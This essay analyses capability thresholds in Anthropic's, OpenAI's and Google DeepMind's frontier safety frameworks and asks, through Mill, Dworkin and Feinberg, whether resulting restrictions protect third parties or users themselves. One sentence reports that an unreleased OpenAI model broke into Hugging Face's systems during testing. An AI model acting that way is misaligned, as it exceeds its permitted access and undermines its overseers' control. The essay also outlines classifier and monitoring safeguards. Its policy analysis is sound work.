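# Capability Thresholds in Frontier Safety Frameworks: Whom They Protect and How Strong Their Evidence Is

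## What is a capability threshold, and what do users lose when one is crossed?

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, defined in advance, at which a model's developer commits to apply stronger safeguards. For example, a developer might say that it will not offer a model to the public without extra protections once the model can seriously help a beginner make a biological weapon. Companies publish these thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, which are their rules for finding and managing severe risks from their most capable ("frontier") models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies with a framework. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but under a California law, a large developer that violates its own framework now risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

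The idea came from the Alignment Research Center, and Anthropic was the first major AI company to act on it. In September 2023 Anthropic (2023) published a Responsible Scaling Policy built on "AI Safety Levels", which it modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Anthropic admitted that the analogy is weak in one respect, because the top biosafety levels concern pathogens that exist, while the upper AI levels concern systems that nobody has built. In December 2023 OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), with a four-step scale from low to critical risk. In May 2024 *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) set out Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". All three companies have since rewritten their texts. Anthropic's latest version dates from July 2026 and Google DeepMind's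 from April 2026. OpenAI's dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026.

### One case, from harm to safeguard

The three companies follow much the same procedure but use different terms for it. Each developer names a severe harm, describes how it could happen, works out which capability would make that possible, tests models for the capability, and requires safeguards once a model has it. The case of the beginner and the biological weapon follows all five steps.

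Developers define the harm first, and they set the bar high. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets it at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That could include a biological attack, but not a burglary planned with a chatbot's help. Anthropic used nearly the same figures in 2023, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) omits them and uses "catastrophic risk" to cover harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems.

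Next the developer describes the path to harm, or threat model, which covers who acts, what the model contributes and who gets hurt. In the biological case, the actor is a terrorist or small group without state backing that has the motive but lacks the skill. The model supplies the missing expertise, for instance by helping to work out why a laboratory procedure failed, and the victims are members of the public. OpenAI tracks this kind of danger only if it meets five conditions. The path must be plausible, the capability measurable and the harm severe. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy, and it must be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. The "net new" condition probably matters most to users, because without it a company could restrict a model for repeating information already available in university libraries.

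The developer derives the threshold from the path to harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the clearest account of this step. Analysts study the main foreseeable routes to severe harm, then identify the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to contribute to it. For the beginner's weapon, that capability is a large enough uplift. Uplift is the increase in what a person can achieve with a model, compared with a stated baseline without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 in 100 beginners could complete a laboratory task using textbooks and the internet, and 15 in 100 could do it if they also had a model. The uplift could be described as ten more people in a hundred or as a tripling, and the two descriptions give quite different impressions. If the model had only repeated what the beginners could already find and use, the uplift would be zero, however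 alarming its answers looked.

Whether a model crosses a threshold therefore depends heavily on the baseline. OpenAI compares against the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind against a world without generative AI. Anthropic originally compared against search engines and textbooks. All of these baselines leave out rival companies' current models, and Anthropic explained why in 2023. If developers could count other firms' dangerous models as part of the baseline, each could use the others to excuse its own. But leaving them out means that a model may show large uplift over the baseline while adding little to what a competitor already sells. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both allow themselves to consider the risk a model adds to what is already available, called marginal risk, when they decide how strong the safeguards must be.

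OpenAI tests its models in two rounds. It first runs automated tests on every new frontier model, and a score set in advance for each test marks the point at which the model may have reached the threshold. The company may then order a "deep dive", such as probing by human experts or a study in a real laboratory. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because refusals would hide what it can do, and they give it the best available supporting software. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since people may later find better ways to draw out the same model's abilities. Google DeepMind allows for this by setting an "alert threshold" slightly below the real one.

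No test score alone determines whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. The results can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but the passes are not strong evidence that the risk is high either. In such cases Anthropic has applied the safeguards anyway, a practice known as precautionary activation. In August 2026, OpenAI similarly announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had "critical" hacking capabilities (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). "Crossing a threshold" can therefore mean just that the developer can no longer justify saying the model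 is below it.

The last step is to apply safeguards. Anthropic calls this an "if-then" commitment, meaning that if a model has the capability, then stricter protections apply. Under OpenAI's rules, a model that reaches the "High" threshold, which covers the example of the beginner's weapon, may go on sale only after safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold, OpenAI commits to halting development until it has specified adequate protections.

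OpenAI gives no number for how much risk is left when it has been "sufficiently" minimised, and this is not unusual. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with Anthropic's the highest. The low scores are not very surprising, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to write their rules, and Anthropic has rewritten its policy since the scoring. But the vagueness still affects users, because nobody outside the company can work out from the framework which restrictions a given test result will bring.

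### What a user can lose

Classifiers handle much of the daily restriction. These smaller AI systems screen requests and answers and block or reroute those they flag. Anthropic developed classifiers for chemical and biological weapons to meet its own stricter standard, which it put into effect in May 2025. In the October 2024 plan for them, which Anthropic (2026) still hosts, one classifier scores the user's request and another scores the answer piece by piece while the main model is still producing it. Slower monitoring follows. In one version of the plan, a cheap model scans the conversations and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. All users lose a little privacy as a result, whether or not a classifier ever stops them.

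Beyond that, the smallest loss is a refused answer, either because the developer trained the main model to decline or because a classifier blocks the exchange. The user loses help with that one request but keeps the rest of the service.

Instead of refusing a flagged request, a developer can use a fallback, which sends the request to a less capable model. The weaker model may answer a textbook question well, but on a hard research problem it may produce something plausible and wrong. A user who does not know about the switch could then be worse off than after a refusal.

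An account ban takes away the whole service, including uses unrelated to biology. OpenAI lists bans, some of them permanent, among its possible safeguards, along with identity checks that make it harder for a banned person to return under a new name. It also lists channels for referring cases to law enforcement.

When access requires vetting, users lack the capability by default and get it only after the developer has checked them. OpenAI calls this "trust-based access". It can involve verifying identity, relying on existing customer relationships, or setting different limits for different users. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its classifiers. Waiting for approval is milder than a ban for any one person, but vetting ranks as heavier here because it affects more people. A ban applies to people the developer believes have broken a rule, while vetting restricts everyone who has not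 yet passed, including people who have done nothing wrong and may not qualify.

Users lose the most when a company does not release a model at all. OpenAI's 2023 rules allowed it to deploy a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or below. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Both companies have since loosened these rules. OpenAI now judges a model's capability and the strength of its safeguards separately, and it can release a model with "High" capability if the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic now promises to delay only in particular circumstances, such as when it has a model that can automate AI research and no competitor is close to having one, though it remains free to pause in others. On paper, at least, the frameworks have moved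 from withholding models towards releasing them with restrictions, which makes the smaller losses more important.

Separate security measures mainly protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any classifiers. Developers limit which employees can reach the weights, monitor access to them and hire outside testers to attempt break-ins. Ordinary customers lose nothing from these measures. But if a developer that normally publishes weights for anyone to download keeps a model's weights private because of a threshold, researchers lose the chance to run or modify the model themselves. Google DeepMind allows for this by weighing the benefits of open release against the risks.

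### Frameworks and usage policies

Some refusals come from a developer's usage policy rather than a capability threshold. Usage policies set out what customers may do with a product, and they cover many harms far smaller than a catastrophe. Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy covers catastrophic risks, while its Usage Policy and its research on social effects address other concerns. Usage policies can also apply before a model reaches a dangerous threshold. The 2023 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy required such models to have an acceptable use policy restricting uses that could do direct and severe harm to individuals. Framework safeguards apply when a model becomes capable enough, or when the developer can no longer show that it is not.

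In practice, usage policies and safety frameworks overlap. When OpenAI bans an account to meet its framework's standard, it does so for a breach of its usage policies. A user who is refused usually cannot tell which document led to the refusal. Companies also draw the boundary between the two in different places. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a catastrophic risk in 2023, then moved it out of the framework in April 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. Five months later, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google DeepMind was adding a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework.

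These restrictions are contentious in biology because so much of the field is dual-use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says that the abilities that help a model reason about biological data or guide an experiment could also help someone with minimal expertise recreate a biological threat. That person would still need access to laboratories and materials, though OpenAI does not regard this barrier as absolute. Because a classifier has only the text as input, it can't distinguish a student from a would-be attacker who may type the same question about why a cell culture died, so a safeguard that blocks the attacker will also block the student.

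Whether the student has a fair complaint depends on whose safety justifies the restriction, the student's own or that of the people an attacker might kill. It also depends on how strong the evidence is that the model gives attackers real help and that withholding its answers makes anyone safer.

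## What separates protecting other people from protecting the user?

A classifier that blocks a student's question about a cell culture withholds the same answer whatever the developer's reason for building it. The reason still matters, because many philosophers accept restricting a competent adult to prevent harm to other people (a third-party-harm ground) but reject doing so for the adult's own good, regardless of what the adult chooses (a paternalist ground). Most rules have several reasons behind them, and it can be hard to tell which one matters most.

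### Mill on poisons and bridges

The best-known version of the distinction is now called the harm principle, which the English philosopher John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859). Under this principle, society may compel or restrain an adult only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good does not justify coercion, though other people may still advise them, argue with them or avoid them. Mill did not extend the principle to children, or to whole peoples he judged unready for liberty.

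Mill called this "one very simple principle". Dworkin, an American philosopher, replied in *Paternalism* (1972) that it is at least two: preventing harm to others sometimes justifies compulsion, and a person's own good never does. He assumed that hardly anyone would dispute the first. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill warned that harm to others does not always justify interference. For example, whoever wins a place in a competitive examination harms the losers, but nobody thinks the state should step in. So a developer who points to possible harm to others has given the right kind of reason for a restriction, but must still show that its benefits outweigh its harms.

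In the same chapter, Mill discussed the sale of poisons, a case close to dual-use technology. He thought a ban would be right if people bought poison only to kill. But they also buy it for innocent and useful purposes, so any restriction that hinders murderers also hinders honest buyers, and Mill counted this as a loss of the buyer's liberty rather than the shopkeeper's. He accepted that governments may act before a crime happens, but he was wary of this power. Almost any freedom makes some crime a little easier, so a government can nearly always cite a crime to justify a restriction.

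Mill therefore judged the possible rules one at a time. He accepted a compulsory warning label, because no buyer can want to be unaware that a substance is poisonous. He rejected requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because it would make poison always expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate uses. He suggested that the seller keep a register of the time of each sale, the buyer's name and address, exactly what they bought and how much, and what they said it was for when asked. Where the buyer had no prescription, the law might also require a witness. These rules would hardly trouble an honest buyer but would make it much harder for a poisoner to escape detection.

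A register works mainly by deterrence, so it suits a crime with few victims and a culprit who cares about getting caught. It is much less suited to a biological attack, which might kill thousands of people before anybody checked the records. Mill's reasoning probably allows stronger measures in that case, since the inconvenience he would accept presumably depends on the harm it prevents.

Mill's harm principle covers "damage, or probability of damage", and he allowed precautions before any crime had taken place, though he left open how probable the damage must be. *SHARD* (2026), a proposal for training AI models to be both safe and helpful, interprets the principle more strictly, as permitting restriction only for demonstrable harm and not for speculative risk.

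In Mill's other example, which is about accidents, someone is about to cross a bridge that an official knows is unsafe, and there is no time to warn them. Mill argued that the official may seize them and turn them back without really infringing their liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires and the walker does not desire to fall into the river. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* explains that the walker's ignorance justifies this temporary restriction. If the walker knows the bridge is unsafe, and it is not certain to collapse, Mill would only warn them, unless they were a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think properly.

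Pope (2004), in *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws*, argues against Mill that the walker did lose some liberty, because they wanted to step onto the bridge and the official stopped them, even if they are grateful a minute later. That seems right, so the official needs a justification, though one may be easy to find here.

### When is a restriction paternalist?

Dworkin later set out three conditions for paternalism in *Paternalism*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An act is paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented to it, and whoever does it acts only because they believe it will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote their good. Interference includes lying to someone and withholding information they have a right to, as well as using force.

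A rule can restrict people other than those it protects. Dworkin calls paternalism "pure" when a rule restricts only the people it protects, as when a law requires passengers to wear seat belts. It is "impure" when the rule also restricts others. A ban on manufacturing cigarettes, for example, restricts manufacturers to protect smokers. Dworkin thought it both mistaken and hypocritical to defend such a ban as ordinary protection of others, like stopping a factory from polluting the air. Smokers can avoid the harm by not smoking, but the factory's neighbours can't avoid breathing the polluted air.

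The distinction helps with AI safeguards because nearly all of them restrict people who pose no danger, which does not by itself make a safeguard paternalist. A classifier that stops a thousand students in order to stop one terrorist is not paternalist, because it protects the terrorist's potential victims, who never agreed to any risk. But if a classifier stops a thousand people from reading about month-long fasts so that one reckless dieter will not try it, the developer is restricting the other 999 to protect the dieter from the dieter's own choice. This is impure paternalism. Dworkin suggested that impure cases may need stronger arguments than pure ones, since they restrict some people for someone else's good.

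The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg drew a different line in *Harm to Self* (1986), between soft and hard paternalism. Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005) quotes the definition of a hard paternalist as someone willing to protect competent adults, against their will, from the harmful results "even of their fully voluntary choices". A soft paternalist steps in only when a choice is not voluntary enough, for example because the person is under threat, has an important fact wrong, or cannot think clearly. Feinberg required a choice to be more voluntary when the possible harm was more serious and permanent.

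In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the bridge case, the walker speaks only Japanese and nobody nearby can explain the danger. A soft paternalist would hold the walker back until it was clear that they understood the danger, then let them cross, even if they meant to die. A hard paternalist might still stop them. Only the hard paternalist overrides an informed choice, so only hard paternalism gives a paternalist reason, in the strict sense, for stopping someone.

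Philosophers have criticised Feinberg's view for allowing too little interference and for allowing too much. Arneson thinks an absolute ban on hard paternalism is fanaticism, because the interference may be tiny and the good at stake enormous. Begon, in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, worries that soft paternalism can become a pretext, since people who distrust a group's choices may assume those choices are not voluntary. A company would make this mistake if it assumed that anyone who asked about a dangerous hobby must be confused. Pope would require the soft paternalist to intervene because the choice looks involuntary, rather than use that as an excuse afterwards. Arneson may well be right that a person's own good is sometimes reason enough to interfere. Even then, a developer would need evidence about the user to rely on that reason, and evidence about the public to rely on public danger.

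The guidelines in *SHARD* are close to Feinberg's view. They say that when a request puts only the user at risk, the model may ask for or offer clarification but may not override the user's choice. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which is about designing AI to support human flourishing, leaves open when a system may resist what a user says they want for the sake of their long-term good, and whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should decide what that good is.

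### Reason, motive, effect and justification

Someone who calls a rule paternalist may be talking about the reason its makers gave, their real motive, the rule's effect on the people it restricts, or the best justification anyone could offer. These can differ. Legislators may originally have required motorcyclists to wear helmets purely for the motorcyclists' own good. But Dworkin reports that the Rhode Island Supreme Court upheld such a law by reasoning that injured riders might become a burden on the public. He found this reasoning very dubious, but he saw from it how hard it is to find a purely paternalist law.

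Grill (2018), in *Paternalism by and towards Groups*, shows that none of the four works well as a definition of paternalism. Effects are a poor guide because they can be accidental. Grill imagines someone who forces a drug user into rehab. The treatment is miserable and fails, but twenty years later the memory of it inspires a bestselling book. That benefit cannot be what makes the act paternalist. Motives are hard to know and vary within a group. Hundreds of lawmakers may vote for one law, some for the sake of the people it restricts and others for the public, their party or their own careers. Likewise, a company's biologists may worry about an epidemic while its lawyers worry about a lawsuit. Official reasons may be mere rhetoric.

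The philosopher Douglas Husak suggested classifying a law by its best rationale instead. Grill objects that if a person's own good is never a good reason for interfering with them, as anti-paternalists believe, then it can never be the best rationale for a law, and no law will count as paternalist. Husak admits this is a problem.

Grill, in *The Normative Core of Paternalism* (2007), proposes applying the label "paternalist" to particular reasons for particular actions rather than to whole actions. A rule can then have both a paternalist reason and a non-paternalist one, and a critic can reject the first without rejecting the rule. Mill treated pub licensing in much this way. He accepted restrictions on who could sell beer when the purpose was to keep public order, but he rejected limits on the number of pubs when the purpose was to reduce temptation, because that treated working people like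 children.

A rule can therefore benefit users without being paternalist. A classifier that blocks instructions for making a nerve agent may save a careless hobbyist from poisoning themselves, but that is a side effect. The developer built the classifier to protect people whom someone else might attack, and would have had just as good a reason to build it if the hobbyist had been immune to the poison.

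### A test with three questions

Outsiders can read the reasons that a developer publishes, measure some of the effects and argue about the justification, but they can rarely see the motive. A practical test should therefore avoid relying on motives. Three questions can be put to any restriction:

1. Who is hurt in the threat model?
2. Would the restriction stand if only a consenting user were at risk?
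3. What lifts it: evidence that others are safe, or evidence that the user can look after themselves?

A developer can make the first question too easy by counting any burden on society as harm to others. The Rhode Island court came close to doing this, and by its reasoning almost every risk people take with their own health would count as a risk to others. *SHARD* helps by defining harm more narrowly, as an identifiable setback to somebody's physical safety, privacy, property or civic standing. The people harmed must also not have agreed to the risk, because otherwise a ban on cigarette manufacturing would count as protecting others.

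The second question is a thought experiment that resembles one in *Antipaternalism as a Filter on Reasons* (Grill, 2015), which describes principled anti-paternalism as a filter. The anti-paternalist discards every reason that appeals to the restricted person's own good, then checks whether the remaining reasons still support the restriction. The second question reverses this. It removes the danger to everyone else and leaves only the danger to the user. If the restriction would still stand, harm to others was not essential to it. The user's own good may be supporting it, or the company may fear lawsuits and bad publicity, which is a different kind of reason.

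This question can miss mixed cases, in which neither the danger to others nor the danger to the user would be enough to justify a restriction, but the two together would. Such a restriction would not be justified if only the user were at risk, so it doesn't seem paternalist, yet it still depends on a paternalist reason. Grill points out that anti-paternalists typically object when a person's own good is decisive in this way. The original filter is worth applying as well because it catches these cases. A restriction that the safety of other people is enough to justify does not need a paternalist reason, even if someone at the company has one.

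The third question is what exceptions a rule allows, since these can reveal more about whom it protects than its stated purpose does. If a rule exists to protect others, a user should be able to get an exemption by showing that others are safe. Proof of skill is harder to interpret, because skill can protect both the user and other people, as a driving test protects both the driver and pedestrians. So when a developer asks users to prove their skill, we need to know whose injury that skill is supposed to prevent.

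| | Harm to others | Soft paternalism | Hard paternalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is hurt? | People who did not agree to the risk | The user | The user |
| Does it stand if only a consenting user is at risk? | No | Only until it is clear that the consent is informed and free | Yes |
| What lifts it? | Evidence that others are safe | Evidence that the user understands and is choosing freely | At most, evidence that the user will not come to harm |

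### An experiment on one's own body

Suppose a healthy adult wants to infect themselves with a microbe to study their own immune response, and asks a model for help. In the first version of the case, the microbe cannot spread to anyone else and the model's answer would be useless to an attacker. The second condition is needed because a disease can be used as a weapon even if it isn't contagious. Anthrax hardly ever passes from person to person, but anthrax sent through the US mail killed five people in 2001.

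In this version, the only person in the threat model is the user, who has consented. On Mill's view, the model should warn the user and then help. Because death is permanent and the choice needs to be clearly voluntary, a soft paternalist could first have the model check that the user understands the risk and is not in crisis. If the answers were satisfactory, the soft paternalist would have no reason to refuse. A developer who still refused would be acting either on paternalist grounds or to protect itself. It could cite the cost of the ambulance and the hospital bed, but this would repeat the helmet argument.

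In the second version, the microbe can spread, so the threat model includes the user's family and other passengers on the bus. The user cannot consent for them. This reason for refusing is harm to others, since it would disappear if those people were not at risk. The user could address it with evidence of containment, such as a place in a proper isolation unit run by somebody qualified, but not with evidence that they understand and accept the danger. Their housemates could perhaps agree to share the risk, since Mill extended liberty to groups who make agreements about things that concern only themselves, but a contagious disease would be hard to keep within the house.

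Actual requests rarely come with such clear facts, and an attacker can claim to be experimenting on themselves. If the answer would help an attacker, the developer can refuse even an honest self-experimenter in order to protect other people. The self-experimenter is then like Mill's honest buyer of poison. They can object that the restriction is too burdensome or that the evidence for it is weak, but not that the developer is being paternalistic. But the developer must show that the answer would help an attacker. Otherwise "an attacker might ask this too" could justify refusing almost anything, which is the abuse Mill feared from preventive government.

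### Does a company that declines to help limit anyone's liberty?

An AI developer could object that Mill's and Feinberg's arguments don't apply to it. Mill was mainly concerned with compulsion and Feinberg with the criminal law, but a developer that refuses a request hasn't forced anyone to do anything. The self-experimenter can go ahead without its help.

There are good arguments for this. Pope notes that failing to give someone a new option does not limit their liberty. Kant, whom Grill quotes, thought he could refuse people what they believed would make them happy, as long as they had no right to demand it from him. Mill argued that people must be free to advise one another to do whatever they are free to do, but did not say anyone has a duty to give advice. English law has long taken a similar view of trade. Public Discourse (2022) cites a 1793 ruling by the Court of King's Bench that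 an ordinary business may turn work away, while ferrymen, innkeepers and common carriers, who transport goods or passengers for the general public, must serve everyone.

However, the line between refusing and restricting is less clear than the objection suggests. Pope also says that a doctor can limit a patient's liberty by refusing a treatment the patient has asked for, and he admits that the distinction depends on which options one assumes the person already had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a father who thinks one of his children is bad with money, so he leaves that child's share to another child, to spend in the first child's interests. The first child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say that the father interfered with anyone's liberty, but his reason looks thoroughly paternalist. A company's refusal could also have a paternalist reason without clearly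 interfering with the user's liberty.

The more practical reply depends on whether the person refused has alternatives. Mill defended the freedom of sellers on the understanding that buyers were equally free to go elsewhere. A Hoover Institution commentary similarly defends the right to refuse customers in a competitive market, but says that railways and gas suppliers with a monopoly have a duty to serve. Even *About Service To All*, an essay that starts from a strong presumption in favour of the shopkeeper, makes an exception when every grocery store in an area refuses to sell to the same person.

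AI developers are somewhere in between. Only a few companies make the most capable models. They compete, but their safety procedures are similar enough that a user refused by one may well be refused by the others. But the user still has libraries, colleagues and weaker models, including some that anyone can download, so going without the best model is less serious than going without food.

The reply is therefore weak when the user could have found the answer in a textbook, and much stronger when only a few models can give it. But the case for restriction also tends to be strongest when few models can give the answer. Refusing to provide large uplift that is not available elsewhere takes more away from honest users, but may also prevent more harm. When the uplift is small, a refusal deprives honest users of little and protects hardly anyone.

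The California law strengthens the reply a little. A large developer can be fined for violating its own framework, so it is not entirely free to waive a restriction in that framework for a customer. The state therefore partly backs the refusal. But the fine enforces a text that the company wrote itself, which is far from a government ban on asking the question.

These arguments show that users are owed good reasons when the leading developers refuse them something important, but not that users have a right to any particular company's help. A refusal is also less serious than a prison sentence, so arguments about the criminal law apply with less force. A company may even be entitled to refuse on openly paternalist grounds, as Kant thought he was. But if it says that a restriction exists to prevent mass casualties, people can fairly expect its threat model to include harm to someone other than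 the user.

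## Whose safety do the written thresholds name?

The leading companies wrote their biological and cyber thresholds to protect people other than the user, whom they treat mainly as a possible attacker. Readers have to infer some of this, because the companies often don't name the victims and none expressly excludes harm to users.

The companies revise their frameworks often. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, still listed July's version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy as current. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page listed April's version 3.1 of its framework as the latest. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing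 AI models. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI was still applying the framework to a new model, as described in its *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It overlaps with the Preparedness Framework but defines catastrophe differently.

### Who gets help, and who gets hurt

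Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, when it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it when a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a kind of specialist of whom only a few hundred exist. Anthropic uses "well-resourced" to mean something like a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from the best universities, because it wants to describe teams that could realistically exist.

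OpenAI also has two levels. "High" capabilities significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm, while "Critical" ones open a new route with no ready precedent. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, meaning help they could not have had without it. A model is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents US health authorities rank as most dangerous. It is also Critical if it could make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment.

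OpenAI's cyber thresholds refer less to people. A High model removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal.

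Google DeepMind's thresholds are the shortest. A model reaches the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN) if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is normally the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a model adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people. That adds 100 expected deaths a year. The model clearly reaches the critical level if "severe scale" describes the attack. If it describes the expected harm, the answer depends on whether 100 deaths a year are enough, and Google DeepMind gives no number.

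| Threshold | Who gets help | Who is hurt | How severe | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Not stated | "Catastrophic damages" | Not stated |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Well-resourced teams | Not stated | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Targets of terrorism | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Tools of 2021 |
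| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | The public | Possibly millions of deaths | Tools of 2021, from the general criteria |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Attackers in general | Targets of cyberattacks | Same floor as biological High | Tools of 2021, from the general criteria |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Lone attackers, or nobody | Military and industrial systems, and OpenAI itself | "Catastrophe" | Tools of 2021, from the general criteria |
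| OpenAI, legal text, CBRN Tiers 2 and 3 | As for High and Critical | Victims of attacks or accidents | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | Tools of 2021 (Tier 2 only) |
| OpenAI, legal text, cyber Tiers 2 and 3 | Small organisations (Tier 2), anyone with a broad goal (Tier 3) | Defended targets, including critical systems | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | Not stated |
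| Google DeepMind, CBRN, tracked level | People with low to medium resources | Targets of attacks | "Significant but not severe" | No generative AI |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN, critical level | People with low to medium resources | Not stated | "Severe" | No generative AI |
| Google DeepMind, cyber, critical level | Not stated | Not stated | "Severe" | No generative AI |

Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so when its models refuse to help with hacking, the refusal has another basis, such as the Usage Policy.

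Anthropic uses its 2023 baseline only for CB-2. Chatbots could already explain a good deal of biology by 2023, so a model has to do more to show uplift over that baseline than over the tools of 2021. All of these baselines are fixed, so each will fall further behind what rival models offer.

### How OpenAI chooses which dangers to track

OpenAI has published the most explicit rules for which dangers belong in a framework. A danger has to meet all five criteria, two of which need more explanation than the others.

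The High threshold can meet the "net new" criterion even though it covers weapons that already exist. OpenAI defines an outcome as new if it could not previously have been achieved at that scale, at that cost, or by that kind of attacker. Governments could make known biological weapons long before 2021, but a novice making one would still count as new.

The requirement that a capability be measurable excludes some very severe harms. In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked categories to a list of areas for further research. It explained that much of the necessary knowledge is secret, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse such requests. A danger's absence from the tracked list therefore does not mean that OpenAI considers it minor or that users face no restrictions.

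The other three criteria (plausibility, severity and lack of a remedy) are easier to apply. An epidemic would qualify, because people would die before anyone could develop a vaccine. A gradual rise in petty fraud probably would not, because banks could respond.

None of the five criteria concerns who suffers the harm or whether they agreed to the risk. Suppose a popular model gave slightly wrong doses for a common medicine, killing thousands of users who followed its advice and no one else. The harm would be plausible, severe and irreversible, and testers could probably measure the error rate. The scale of the harm could be new, though OpenAI might say that bad medical advice is not. OpenAI doesn't track this danger, but it could start to without changing the criteria.

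### How many deaths count as a catastrophe?

OpenAI's own framework sets its floor at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. In its legal text, OpenAI includes any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The legal floor is at least 20 times lower for deaths and 100 times lower for money.

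The lower figures come from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The act counts serious injuries as well as deaths, while OpenAI's summary mentions only deaths. In 1995, members of the Aum Shinrikyo sect released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and severely injuring about 50. A similar attack would probably exceed California's threshold, but it would fall short of 50 deaths and far short of thousands.

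OpenAI mainly uses the floor to choose which kinds of danger to track, and its size has little effect on what triggers a restriction. Tiers 2 and 3 of OpenAI's legal text reuse the wording of its High and Critical biological thresholds almost exactly, even though the floor there is much lower. The High threshold covers help with "known biological or chemical threats" and does not require that each one could kill thousands. Helping a novice make a chemical weapon that might kill a dozen people could therefore still count, so a chemistry question may be refused even if the feared attack would not have killed thousands.

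Google DeepMind's framework has explicitly covered smaller attacks since April 2026, when the company added "tracked capability levels" below its critical ones for harm that is significant but not severe. For CBRN, a model reaches the tracked level when the uplift it gives creates a material risk of attacks on that smaller scale. The company must then assess the risk that remains after safeguards and find it acceptable before releasing the model to the public. At the critical level, it must also produce a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. The framework has no tracked level for cyberattacks.

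Google DeepMind gives no figures for either "significant" or "severe", so outsiders cannot tell whether an attack like the one in Tokyo belongs in the lower or upper tier. An outside analysis by frontierrisk, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the tracked levels but criticised the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The criticism seems fair, especially for the lower tier, because most people would agree that a pandemic is severe but could easily disagree about which smaller attacks are "significant". The new tier can restrict users over smaller harms than before, but those harms are still attacks on other people.

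At the other extreme, Anthropic reserves CB-2 for weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19, which has killed more than seven million people by official counts. It gives no number for CB-1. Like OpenAI, Anthropic keeps its own idea of catastrophe separate from the law's. It declines to use any legal definition of catastrophic risk in its policy and addresses SB 53's requirements in separate documents.

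### What the laws protect

GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, but the three laws define the danger differently.

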